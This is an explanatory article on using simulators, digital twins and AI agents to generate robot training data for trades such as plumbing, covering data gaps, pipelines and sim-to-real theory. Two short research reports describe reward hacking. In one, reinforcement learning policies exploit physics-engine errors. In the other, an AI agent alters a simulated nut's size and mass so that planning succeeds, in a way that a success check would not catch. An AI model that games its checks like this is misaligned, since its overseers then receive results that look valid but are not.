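# Synthetic data from digital twins and the pace of automation in manual trades

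## Why robots have so little data on manual trades

Synthetic data is training data that a computer generates, rather than data that cameras and sensors record in the real world. In robotics, most of it comes from simulators, programs that compute how objects move, collide and look, so that a virtual robot can practise a job thousands of times at little cost. A digital twin is a simulated copy of one particular real thing, such as a kitchen or a pump. Many of the newest robots learn from recorded experience, but almost none exists for plumbing, electrical work, welding and repair. If simulation could supply that experience, machines might take on skilled physical work sooner than real recordings alone would allow.

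Replacing a leaking shut-off valve under a kitchen sink is an ordinary job. The plumber empties the cabinet, finds the leak, shuts the water off further up the line, then steadies the valve with one wrench and turns the nut with another. After removing the old valve, the plumber cleans the pipe end and tightens the new valve enough to seal without crushing the pipe. The plumber then turns the water back on and runs a finger round the joint to feel for damp.

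To learn this job from records, a robot would need pictures of the cabinet, some taken close to the hand because the wrench hides the nut. It would need the position of its arms and tools many times a second, and the command that produced each movement. It would also need force measurements showing how hard the old nut resisted and how the resistance rose as the new one seated. The records would have to include problems such as a crossed thread, a slipping wrench or a drip after the water comes back on, and what the plumber did next.

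*The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement formally. Ξ(t) is the complete state of the robot, the objects, the surroundings and anyone else involved at time t, and the full experience of a job is Ξ(t) from start to finish. A recording keeps only O(Ξ(t)), where O is whatever the sensors and annotations capture. Under the sink, the pressure of the nut on the pipe is part of Ξ but is not normally recorded. On this account, a failed attempt can be excellent data if the record shows what failed and why.

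### How a robot learns from records

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. A *demonstration* is a recording of what the robot sensed and did while performing a task once. People usually record demonstrations through *teleoperation*, steering the robot by remote control. *Imitation learning* then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions.

*Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) shows how much operator time this takes for a single chore. The researchers recorded 200 ordinary demonstrations of about a minute and a half each. They trained a policy on those, let it run, and had an operator take over when it went wrong, which produced 50 correction recordings of about two minutes each. In total, operators spent between six and seven hours controlling the robot, not counting the time to reset the scene.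 Each frame held images from the wrist and head cameras, the state of both arms' joints, the speed of the wheeled base, and a target action taken from the operator's controls. The listed data include no touch measurements.

In *reinforcement learning*, a robot learns by trial and error and receives a score, called the reward, for success. A robot moving at random may never succeed, and so may never earn a reward to learn from. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Rewarding only the finished task failed. Adding rewards for intermediate steps produced a clumsy technique after 50 hours of training, while using 25 human demonstrations cut the time to about six hours and improved the technique. Even training in simulation therefore tends to work better when it starts from some record of people doing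 the task.

A *vision-language-action model* is a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A single text model trained on enormously varied data can handle requests that nobody specifically prepared it for. Developers hope for the same in robotics, which is why the amount of recorded robot data matters so much.

### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) measures text and robot data in hours, counting text as the time a person would need to read it and robot data as the time someone spent recording it. Goldberg credits the method to Kevin Black of the robot company Physical Intelligence.

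In Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast interview, Goldberg compares the text used to train a very large language model with the data collected for robots. The text is equivalent to 600 million books, which would take 1.2 billion hours to read at about two hours each. Physical Intelligence had collected about 10,000 hours of teleoperation, which Goldberg counts as one year of collection. At that rate, matching the 1.2 billion hours would take 120,000 years, rounded down to 100,000 in the headline figure.

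Some of the rounding is generous. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, so 1.2 billion hours of reading would take about 137,000 years without sleep, or about 410,000 years at eight hours a day. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) gives a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) per word, so 1.2 billion hours is roughly 22 trillion words, or 28 trillion tokens. A smaller training set would take proportionally less time to read. Two trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Meta's older Llama 2 model, would take a little under 10,000 years without sleep. The estimate gives a sense of scale, but even its first digit is uncertain.

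In September 2026, the largest open collection of recordings of robots performing tasks was ABC-130K, which Allshire, Singh and colleagues released in June with *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026). It holds 3,553 hours of teleoperation on two-armed robots, in 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks. Older public sets are mostly smaller. *UniWAM* (2026) draws only about 365 hours from DROID and 80 from BridgeData, both widely used in academic work. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language model's training text.

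Private and pooled collections are bigger. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the robot data reported for leading models at 10,000 to 20,000 hours each, and *PrimeSim* (2026) merges open and private datasets from 22 robot platforms. Collections recorded without a robot are larger still. *RxBrain* (2026) describes RealOmni-Open, for which people did household tasks with handheld grippers. In *GEN-1*, the start-up Generalist reports more than half a million hours of "physical interaction data", which come from pincers that people wear while they work, according to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

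| Collection | Hours | What made the movements | Hours of text (Goldberg's 1.2 billion) per recorded hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | Teleoperated robots | about 340,000 | Allshire and colleagues |
| Training data of π0, Physical Intelligence's first model | about 10,000 | Robots | about 120,000 | *Vision-Language-Action Models* |
| RealOmni-Open | over 13,000 | People with handheld grippers | about 92,000 | *RxBrain* |
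| PrimeSim pool | 30,110 | Robots, with some handheld and simulated data | about 40,000 | *PrimeSim* |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | People wearing pincers | about 2,400 | Generalist |

The half a million hours in the last row equal 50 years by Goldberg's measure, compared with the one year he counted in his 2025 editorial. If data collected without a robot counts, the gap is already down to thousands to one. Whether an hour of such data is as useful as an hour of robot data is a separate question.

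### What reading time leaves out

Reading time measures how much text went into a language model, not how much experience a trade requires. Nobody has shown that a robot needs as many hours to become a competent plumber as a person would need to read that text. A human apprentice becomes a plumber in four or five years of work, which is roughly 10,000 hours, or one year by Goldberg's count. The apprentice starts with a body, two practised hands and a childhood spent handling objects, but the comparison still suggests that 100,000 years is a poor estimate of what the job requires.

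In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg argues that robots will need much more data than language models did, because controlling a robot is more complex than producing text. He also points out that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data.

That last constraint limits each robot, but a fleet loosens it. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* repeats the calculation in tokens. It assumes that a robot records ten frames a second, each worth only one useful token because successive frames are so alike. At that rate, one robot would need more than 6,300 years of nonstop recording to collect two trillion tokens. Allowing for idle time and useless footage, the post raises this to 70,000 robot-years. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people,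 to get 0.7 years.

The post acknowledges that each divisor is a guess. It says the assumption most likely to fail is that simulated, human and robot data each contribute something different. If the hard part of robotics turns out to be the physics between gripper and object, there may be no substitute for real recordings. Removing just the factor for simulation raises the estimate from 0.7 years to seven, so the post's optimism depends on the disputed assumption.

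### Why the trades are worse off

Language models began with text that people had already written. *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that the equivalent data for robots does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. Whether a job has data therefore depends heavily on where robots already work, and hardly any work in the places plumbers do, such as under sinks.

Factories have many robots, but Goldberg notes that companies save little of the data, partly because a welding robot on a car line repeats nearly the same motion all day, so even a complete record would teach little about welding an unfamiliar joint. Homes have few robots, but researchers have set up tables with towels and cups to collect data on household tasks. Folding is the largest category in ABC-130K, at 883 hours. Tool use gets 321 hours, about 9% of the total, and Allshire and colleagues give zipping jackets, sealing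 bags, turning keys and sweeping with a dustpan as examples. Their examples closest to trade work are pushing plugs into sockets and sorting screws and nuts by type, which are still quite different from a job like freeing a corroded nut.

Surgery is also skilled handwork, but surgeons already do some of it by steering robots, and a computer can log the robots' movements during ordinary operations. Plumbers don't work through a machine that could record their movements. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) gathers 780 hours of medical robot data, with more than 100 hours for each of four operations, including gallbladder removal and hernia repair.

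Work sites also differ. An air-conditioning technician, for example, meets different systems and faults in Miami than in Minneapolis, according to HUMXN (2026), a data company that pays for home repairs in three American cities to record them. The company also says that very little trade expertise exists in a form AI can learn from. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the public collections support the claim. HUMXN's technicians wear equipment that records the job from their point of view, including what they look at, what they test and which tool they pick, but the video alone does not show how hard they pull.

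Much of the work is also hidden from view, since the back of a valve faces the wall and a circuit fault may be behind plaster. Mistakes complicate the steps that follow, because a rounded nut requires a different tool and a cracked fitting requires a new plan. According to *Teach and Grow*, a set of successful demonstrations is least likely to include unstable grasps, near collisions and the situations that follow earlier errors. These are a large part of repair work. They are also expensive to record on purpose, because a botched valve repair, unlike a botched towel fold, can flood a cabinet.

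Plumbers often rely on touch where they cannot see, and touch is the scarcest kind of data. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg estimates that a human hand has about 15,000 sensors and says that no robot can feel a shoelace begin to slip. Few datasets record touch, and although RealOmni-Open does, its tactile signals come from household tasks. Goldberg also notes that for many years surgeons operated through robots that gave them no sense of touch, relying instead on how tissue deformed on camera. Touch may therefore be less essential than it seems, but surgeons have a camera pointed at the work, and a plumber reaching behind a pipe often has no such view.

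### Simulators, twins and cousins

Simulation is appealing because it avoids most of these obstacles. For example, a simulated cabinet can be flooded a thousand times. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes synthetic data as data generated from a sufficiently detailed and realistic model, which can enrich or replace real data. A simulator runs such a model and records how the simulated system behaves, and that record becomes the training data.

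A plain simulator can model a generic sink and valve, with friction set to a plausible value. A *digital twin*, in the strict sense, is a computer model of one real object, robot or place, which engineers build from measurements and correct as new ones come in. The twin of a certain kitchen cabinet would have that cabinet's dimensions, its pipe run and, ideally, the actual stiffness of its old valve. Roboticists often use the term more loosely, for any faithful-looking virtual copy. Understanding AI, for instance, describes Figure as using a "digital twin" in a physics simulator to train its Figure 02 robot to walk. That twin is a model of the robot's design, and the term doesn't imply a continuing link to one particular machine.

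A *digital cousin* keeps the function of the real scene but deliberately changes its shapes, layout or materials. One measured cabinet can be turned into hundreds of variants, with the pipe further left or the valve turned round. Training on an exact twin prepares a robot for one site, but plumbers rarely return to the same sink. Cousins are better suited to preparing a robot for sinks that nobody has measured.

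All of these run into the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. Liu and David attribute it to idealised assumptions about factors such as friction, lighting and sensor delay, and warn that training carries the simulator's errors into the policy. Goldberg argues in his editorial that the gap is worst for manipulation. Policies for flying and walking transfer well from simulation, but manipulation depends on shifting contacts, small deformations and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In the Robot Report interview, he includes the tasks of plumbers and electricians among those for which simulation "doesn't seem to work". Experiments over the past two years have tested that claim.

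The questions are how much of the missing record synthetic data can replace, and whether replacing it would let robots do trade jobs sooner. Acceleration here means that a policy reaches the same success rate on real jobs, in buildings the robot has never entered, with fewer hours of real recording. A better score in the simulator alone does not count as acceleration.

Which hours of real data simulation replaces matters as much as how many. Suppose, for illustration, that a trade needs 100,000 hours of real data and a fleet can record 20,000 a year. Recording it all would take five years, or six months if simulation replaced nine-tenths of the hours. But if half of the hours involve forceful contact, such as tightening, cutting and prying, and simulation replaces nine-tenths of only the other half, 55,000 hours remain, which would take two years and nine months to record. Even perfect simulation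 of the easier half would leave two and a half years of recording. A shortage of data may also not be the only obstacle. If grippers are too weak to turn a seized nut, or a robot costs more than a plumber, getting the data sooner would do little to speed up automation.

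## How a digital twin is turned into training data

Suppose a robot has to tighten the nut on a pipe fitting at the back of a cramped kitchen cabinet, and nobody has recorded a robot doing it. Engineers can copy the cabinet in simulation, give its parts physical properties and create many variants of the copy. They then generate successful examples of the task in each variant, train a policy on them and test it on a real robot. Each step can introduce errors. Building a single scene used to take a lot of skilled manual work, but during 2026 AI agents began to take over much of it.

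### Copying the cabinet

The digital twin can start from a phone video. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how far away each pixel is in one frame of the video, which gives a cloud of points in space. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, names the objects in view. Other models cut one object out of the picture and fill in the hole, and the system repeats this until the foreground is empty. Under a sink, for example, it might remove a bottle of detergent first and then the fitting behind it. Another model turns each cut-out into a mesh, a surface of small triangles, and the system shifts the mesh until it lines up with the points. This takes about five minutes per object. Three more minutes of hand correction per object raise the score for matching the real shapes from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99, where 1 is perfect.

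The mesh determines where the wrench and nut touch, but meshes of whole rooms tend to look artificial. For appearance, engineers often use Gaussian splats, which are clouds of coloured, partly transparent blobs that software adjusts until they reproduce the video from every camera position. Splats alone are bad for physics because their real-world scale is ambiguous and the surfaces extracted from them are noisy, as Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HyperSim*. Their system adds a laser scan of the room and derives a mesh aligned with the blobs, so the simulator can draw the blobs and compute collisions with the mesh.

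A cabinet is hard to copy. The video never shows the back of the nut, so the mesh model has to fill in that part. SimFoundry also assumes that everything rests on one flat surface, which fits objects on a table better than a valve hanging from a pipe. Even on tables, small errors in position matter. In *ARSTAG*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2026) built scenes from single photographs. Before a final height correction, objects sat a median of 34 mm above or below the surface that should have supported them, so they fell or jumped when the simulation started. The correction reduced the median gap to 0.1 mm.

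Fine detail can also disappear at this stage. To compute collisions quickly, SimFoundry approximates each mesh with simpler convex blocks, and a screw thread is usually finer than the blocks. *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept the detailed mesh for a simulated USB-C plug, whose clearance in the socket is under a millimetre. If the copied nut is a millimetre too wide, the wrench opens a millimetre too far in every demonstration, and the policy learns a grip that slips on the real nut.

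### Setting the physics

Video does not record forces, so the masses, friction and stiffness have to come from somewhere else. The simplest option is to guess them. SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction. *ManiTwin* (2026) does the same for 100,000 household objects, including wrenches and pliers. Its model estimates each object's material, size, mass and friction from eight views, and human reviewers check a sample. This is probably good enough for picking up a wrench, but a clean nut and a corroded one can look much alike and need very different amounts of force to turn.

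Handbooks are a second source. The usual engineering rule for a threaded joint is T = K·d·F, where T is the torque on the nut, d the thread diameter, F the force clamping the joint together, and K a number that accounts for friction in the threads and under the nut. For dry steel, K is about 0.2. If corrosion raises it to 0.3, a policy that learned in simulation to stop at the torque calculated for 0.2 would clamp the joint with only two-thirds of the intended force, and the joint might leak.

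Engineers can replace the guess with a measurement through *system identification*. They move the real object, record what happens and adjust the simulator's values until the simulated motion matches. For the nut, a robot with a force sensor in its wrist could turn a real one and record how the torque rises with the angle. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) notes that such measurements also reveal how uncertain each value is, which helps engineers choose the variants later. The paper singles out friction as hard to model. Simulators often underestimate it, and the trained policy then sends commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

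Correct values do not help if the simulator lacks the effect they describe. Many simulators treat objects as rigid, and a rigid fitting cannot squeeze, so the simulation lacks the gradual rise in resistance that a plumber feels as the joint seals. Engineers have to add it as a separate rule or use a solver for deformable parts. RoboSimStudio allows both. It can compute a sponge with one physics engine and the robot with another, and it models polishing with an equation for how fast rubbing removes material. An operator can also steer the simulated robot with a small hand-held arm whose motors push back on contact, and so feel whether the simulated forces are plausible. A plumber could use such a device to reject a simulated nut that turns too easily.

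### Making variants

*Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning* (Dai, Wong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the digital cousin and a way to make cousins automatically. The software identifies each object in a photograph and searches a library of 3D models for several that resemble it, such as cabinets with a similar layout of handles and drawers. Policies trained on the cousins succeeded in 90% of real trials without real training data, against 25% for policies trained on the exact twin. In simulated tests on the twin, policies trained on every available model in the nearest categories did worse than the policy trained on the twin itself, so resemblance to the real scene matters as well as variety.

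SimFoundry generates cousins itself, without depending on a library. A vision-language model lists an object's functional parts and proposes changes to their shape, structure or surface. An image model draws the changed object, and a check throws out implausible results before the system builds a new mesh. Ranawaka and colleagues compared training on 1,000 demonstrations with one pot to training on 1,000 spread across that pot and nine cousins. On real pots that neither policy had trained on, adding the cousins raised the success rate for putting the pot on a stove from 14% to 64%. For throwing away trash with the same two-armed robot, success on new real objects rose only from 2% to 8%. The system can also rearrange the scene or propose related tasks, but the large gains from these variations were measured in simulation.

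*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's settings at random, with or without cousins. Muratore and colleagues write its aim as

J(θ) = E<sub>ξ∼p(ξ)</sub>[J(θ, ξ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, ξ for one set of simulator settings, such as a friction value and a camera position, and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the software draws them. J(θ, ξ) is the score the policy earns under those settings, so training maximises the average score over all the simulated worlds. A high average does not always guarantee success on a real robot. For example, if one nut in a thousand is seized, failing on seized nuts barely lowers the average.

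The ranges in recent systems look like this:

| What varies | Range | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between a command and the arm's movement | 2 to 8 control steps | Li and colleagues |
| Background and lighting | 539 panoramic images | Li and colleagues |
| Position of the object, changed while the gripper approaches | 2 to 20 cm, with any rotation, up to three times | Dong and colleagues |
| Sponge stiffness and layout | Several stiffnesses, 30 layouts | *RoboSimStudio* |

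Only the last row involves a material property. Li and colleagues and Ranawaka and colleagues list variations in appearance, layout and timing, but tightening a nut depends mostly on friction. For the cabinet, an engineer might draw K from between 0.1 and 0.4, and that range would matter more than the colour of the walls. Choosing the range takes judgement. If it is too narrow, the real nut may fall outside it, and if it is too wide, the policy may learn a cautious movement that never fully tightens the nut. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with the few settings that matter, because the computation needed for averaging grows exponentially with their number. They also advise against impossible values such as negative masses, which can make the simulation unstable.

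Li and colleagues tested background randomisation in simulated screw-grasping. With a fixed background, the policy trained without background variation succeeded 87.5% of the time, against 72.5% for the policy trained with it. When the background changed, the policy trained without variation never succeeded, while the one trained with it succeeded 77.5% of the time. A plumbing robot works against a new background at every job, so it would need training with varied backgrounds.

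### Producing successful movements

Each variant now needs an example of the nut being tightened properly. The simplest way to produce one is with a script. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so the robot does not need to see at this stage. A motion planner finds a collision-free path to the nut, and a short program closes the wrench, turns it and releases. Dai and colleagues scripted opening, closing, picking and placing, and Li and colleagues had AI agents write the scripts. Scripts work well for moving things around but less well where a person would adjust by feel, because someone has to write down the adjustment.

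The second method starts from people. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, record about ten human demonstrations of a task and cut each one into segments, each tied to a single object. For the nut, these might be fitting the wrench and turning it. When the nut appears in a new place, the software moves the segment with it:

C′<sub>t</sub> = O′ · O⁻¹ · C<sub>t</sub>

C<sub>t</sub> is the gripper's position and orientation at moment t in the original recording, and O and O′ are the nut's position and orientation in the recording and in the new scene. Multiplying by O⁻¹ expresses the gripper's movement relative to the nut in the recording, and multiplying by O′ applies that movement to the nut in the new scene, so the wrench approaches the nut in the same way wherever the nut sits. A straight-line movement joins the segments, the simulated robot carries out the whole sequence,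 and the software keeps the attempt only if it succeeds.

The researchers generated more than 50,000 demonstrations across 18 tasks from around 200 human ones. In simulated nut-and-bolt assembly, a policy trained on ten human demonstrations succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one trained on 1,000 demonstrations generated from those ten succeeded 92.7% of the time. With two successively wider ranges of starting positions, the success rates were 81.3% and 72.7%. In a separate comparison, 200 generated demonstrations trained a policy about as well as 200 human ones, which suggests that much of what operators record by hand may be repetition. All these nut-and-bolt tests took place in the simulator that produced the training data.

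MimicGen copies positions but not forces, so the copied movement may stall halfway if the new nut is stiffer than the recorded one. In a cabinet, the straight line joining two segments may also run through the drainpipe. The method requires the order of the subtasks and the location of each object during data generation, which are easy to get in a simulator. Dong and colleagues object that stitched movements can be jerky, and use planners for their own data.

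The third method is reinforcement learning. It can find techniques that no script contains, but it also exploits errors in the simulator. Muratore and colleagues cite agents that learned to take advantage of a physics engine in unintended ways. If the simulator lets a wrench sink slightly into a pipe, a policy rewarded for turning the nut may learn to brace the wrench inside the pipe. On the real fitting, that movement would damage the pipe or jam.

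### Discarding failures, rendering and training

Software then checks each attempt, discards the failures and renders what the robot's cameras would have seen. For every task, Li and colleagues kept 1,000 successes lasting roughly 11 to 20 seconds each, with views from the head and both wrists. That comes to between three and five and a half hours of robot experience per task without an operator. The amount mattered. With 50 screw-grasping demonstrations the trained policy never succeeded in simulation. It reached 27.5% with 200, 52.5% with 500 and 62.5% with 1,000. (Some teams use video models to produce or repaint the images instead of a conventional renderer.)

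The check decides which attempts count as successes, so a poor one lets bad examples into the training data. If it tests only whether the nut has turned far enough, a cross-threaded nut passes. Filtering also unintentionally removes the hardest cases. In the ARSTAG work, the scripted expert found no way to grasp a nut lying flat on the table, so the data for placing a nut on a plate contained only upright nuts. The researchers also started every real trial with the nut upright, so the best policy's 67.5% success rate on that task applies only to upright nuts. Under the sink, the failed attempts would probably be those where the nut sits closest to the wall.

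Keeping only clean successes also leaves out examples of recovering from mistakes. Li and colleagues deliberately knocked the simulated arm off course or made it miss its grasp, then recorded only the correction that followed. In a test where the first grasp failed and the object moved, policies trained with these recordings and varied control delays succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for policies trained without them.

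### The real robot, and back again

The trained policy then runs on a real arm. Li and colleagues tested three policies on seven tabletop tasks, with 40 trials for each policy on each task. The best, a vision-language-action model called π0.5 that they further trained on their simulated data, succeeded in 74.6% of trials on average. It grasped a screw by its shaft 90% of the time. Inserting a screw, which is closer to plumbing, remained difficult in exploratory trials. The researchers suggest this may be due to the precise alignment it needs, differences between simulation and reality, or the shape of the gripper. Dong and colleagues had a humanoid robot pick a plug out of a deep bin, which is at least somewhat cramped, and it succeeded in 75% of 20 trials without real demonstrations.

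A failure on the real robot can reveal what the simulation left out. In the RoboSimStudio work, one arm held a bar while the other wiped a marker stripe off it with a sponge. The policy had learned to wipe the whole stripe in simulation, where the bar's supports were fixed in place. During one real run, the wiping pushed a support aside and the sponge lost contact. An AI agent received the video and a description of the failure, found the wrong assumption and let the supports move. The simulated bar then shifted and tipped too. A simulated pipe bolted rigidly to the wall would contain the same kind of error, because real pipes flex when someone pulls on a wrench.

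### AI agents as builders of simulators

Much of the work is deciding which object is the nut, lining up coordinates, writing the script and finding the cause of simulation errors, such as a wrench falling through the floor. AI models now do a good part of this. SimFoundry uses them within a fixed sequence of steps. To make a cabinet door open, for instance, one model writes code that places the hinge, a simulator swings the door, and a second model checks the video and gives feedback until the movement looks right. People still tune the scene for a few minutes and record 10 to 15 demonstrations for each task, which MimicGen then uses to generate many more.

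ARSTAG turns one photograph and a written instruction into training data without human demonstrations. A coordinating agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, assigns the reconstruction, the demonstrations and the training to three other agents and sends work back when something fails. In one run, the grasp planner found no way to pick up a flat nut. The reconstruction agent enlarged the nut by half, stood it upright and set its mass to 20 grams, and the planner then found 897 possible grasps. These changes were sensible for moving a nut onto a plate, but if the task had been tightening, the nut would no longer have fit the pipe and the demonstrations would still have passed the check.

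Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried this conversion at scale in *Agentic Real2Sim*. Their AI agents tried to rebuild 500 recordings from DROID, the public collection of robot demonstrations, as simulations in which the recorded movement has the same result. The agents succeeded on 242 (48%), by a fairly lenient standard that required a pass from only one of three AI judges. Clutter, poor light and hidden objects, all of which are found in a cabinet, made failure more likely. Where the researchers could measure position, the simulated objects were off by an average of 107 mm, several times the width of a pipe nut. They did not check masses or friction, because a short recording gives little information about either.

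An outside test in November, *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026), ran the released Agentic Real2Sim software with a small open model. Converting one recording took a median of 46 minutes. On the 27 test recordings the software converted, the simulated motion matched the real video less closely than the predictions of a learned world model, a program trained to predict what happens after an action. The testers had switched off a step that shifts objects until the robot can grasp them, so the result reflects the raw accuracy of the reconstruction.

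Better language models alone may not raise the 48% by much. Chen and colleagues tested four models on 100 of the recordings, and successes ranged from 37 to 48. The cheapest, the open model Gemma 4, had the most successes and cost $2.62 in total, while GPT-5.4 cost about 31 times as much. The models mainly chose between options that other software had prepared, so most of the remaining errors came from the vision and simulation tools. When Gemma 4 had to do the whole conversion without a prepared workflow in another test, it failed on all three recordings it tried.

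More recent models with better tools have done more. In RoboSimStudio, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each worked as a general-purpose coding agent and built a working simulation of the sponge task from a phone video in about an hour. They used the toolkit's ready-made robots, materials and physics engines. Over 14 rounds in simulation, software then increased the share of the stripe that the program wiped from 0% to 100%. This was a single task, and the match with reality was judged mostly by eye, so the result is promising but does not yet measure reliability.

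### Why programming skill carries over

These results matter for the trades because a simulated cabinet is largely software. A text file lists the objects, their positions and their friction values, and both the tightening movement and the test for success can be programs. When something is wrong, the simulator returns an error message, a record of contacts or an image of a nut floating in mid-air, and an agent can correct the code and run it again within minutes. Coding agents already learn to work this way on ordinary software, where examples are plentiful and checks are automatic. Researchers have started to measure this ability directly with *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that build interactive simulations from video.

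An agent can write a simulated scene in which a robot can tighten a nut without ever having seen a robot do it, so progress made on programming data can produce training data for plumbing. If each scene takes an hour, 100 agents working in parallel could build 10,000 simulated cabinets in 100 hours, and each cabinet could yield many demonstrations. Recording the same variety by teleoperation would mean taking robots into 10,000 kitchens.

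The weak point is the feedback, because a simulator can show that a scene crashes or that a wrench misses the nut, but not that real nuts of that age need twice the torque. In the sponge task, a real robot had to fail before the agent found that the simulation left out the movement of the supports. Agents could use a few hundred torque readings from old fittings to set the friction range for thousands of simulated cabinets, but someone still has to take those readings, and none of these systems has yet been tried on a pipe fitting.

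## What theory says about transfer from simulation

Any simulated cabinet will get some of the physics wrong. How much an error hurts the robot's performance depends on the length of the job and on whether the robot can recover from a surprise. Theorists have worked out both relationships for simulators in general. Most of their results are upper bounds on the loss that errors of a given size can cause, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

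### How small errors add up

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the basic result, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It applies to a job divided into steps. At each step the robot acts and the situation changes, partly by chance, so a simulator assigns a probability to each possible next situation. Let p be the largest share of this probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong situations at any step. If a real wrench slips off the nut once in 1,000 steps, the simulated wrench never slips, and the simulator is otherwise accurate, p is 0.001.

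Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked how far the simulated and real futures still overlap as the steps go by. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − p of the overlap, so at least (1 − p)<sup>H</sup> remains after H steps. For a task scored only on final success, it follows that one policy's success rates in simulation and in reality satisfy

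|simulated rate − real rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − p)<sup>H</sup>

If p = 0.001 and a robot chooses a movement ten times a second, closing a shut-off valve in 20 seconds takes 200 steps, and the bound is 18 percentage points. A policy that always succeeds in simulation would then succeed on at least 82% of real valves. Replacing the valve might take 40 minutes, or 24,000 steps. The bound is then almost exactly 100 points, so a perfect score in simulation guarantees almost nothing about success on real valves. To bring the bound back to 18 points, the simulator would have to be 120 times more accurate, with p at one in 120,000.

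Lobel and Parr prove that nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions. Their example has one good situation and one bad one. In one version, the robot always stays in the good situation. In the other, it has a small chance at every step of falling into the bad one permanently. Stripping a thread is similarly irreversible, whereas the robot can pick up a dropped wrench. The bound does not account for recovery, so it is probably too pessimistic about jobs where most mistakes are fixable.

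It also treats a small error as a complete mismatch. If the simulator places the nut exactly 0.1 mm from where the real one ends up, the two predictions don't overlap at all and p is 1, even though the wrench would still fit. The numbers above therefore suit events such as slips better than small shifts in position. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) prefer measures for continuous quantities that account for the distance between the two predictions.

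The original lemma covered tasks that earn a reward at every step, and its bound grows with the square of the task's effective length, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Lobel and Parr found that the bound counts the same misplaced probability more than once. On long tasks, the bound can exceed the highest score available.

A policy trained in simulation can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound on the simulator's error. Suppose the best policy for closing real valves succeeds 95% of the time and the bound is 18 points. The simulator could score that policy as low as 77%. Training could then settle on another policy that also scores 77% in simulation but closes only 59% of real valves, 36 points below the best.

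Reinforcement learning makes such a bad choice more likely, because it searches for whatever scores well, including errors. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single crucial step, which the policy then learns to visit repeatedly. They propose building the simulator M̂ as a contest:

min<sub>M̂</sub> max<sub>π</sub> |V<sub>π</sub>(M) − V<sub>π</sub>(M̂)|

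Here V<sub>π</sub>(M) is the score of policy π in the real world M. One player looks for the policy whose real and simulated scores differ most, and the other corrects the simulator to shrink that difference. Finding that policy is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward at each step is the simulator's error at that step, so the search leads to the situations most worth measuring. In experiments on simple control tasks, this method cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered to the policy.

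Dann and colleagues consider it inefficient for a model of limited capacity to aim to be a digital twin indistinguishable from the real environment. Their example is a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it ranks every policy correctly.

### Training on a family of worlds

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, offers a different kind of protection. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe the simulator as a family of worlds that share the same task but differ in settings such as friction. One of them is the real world, and the robot doesn't know which. Their measure of failure is

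Gap(π) = V*<sub>real</sub> − V<sup>π</sup><sub>real</sub>

V*<sub>real</sub> is the best score any policy could earn in the real world, even one designed with full knowledge of the real-world settings. V<sup>π</sup><sub>real</sub> is the score the simulation-trained policy earns there. A robot tightening nuts, for example, might earn points whenever it makes progress. The robot can earn at most one point per step, so the gap between the two scores over H steps cannot exceed H.

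Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average score across a family of simulated worlds, with every world counting equally. They also assume that the real world belongs to this family, and that the robot can get from any situation to any other within a limited number of steps on average. The robot receives no real training data.

| Conditions | How the gap can grow with the number of steps H |
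|---|---|
| A finite number of worlds, and for every pair some action whose results differ | At most like (log H)³ |
| A finite number of worlds, some perhaps nearly identical | At most like √H, apart from logarithms |
| A continuous range of settings, with scores that change smoothly near the real one | Also like √H, but divided by the chance of drawing a world close to the real one |
| Recovery not always possible | Can be proportional to H |

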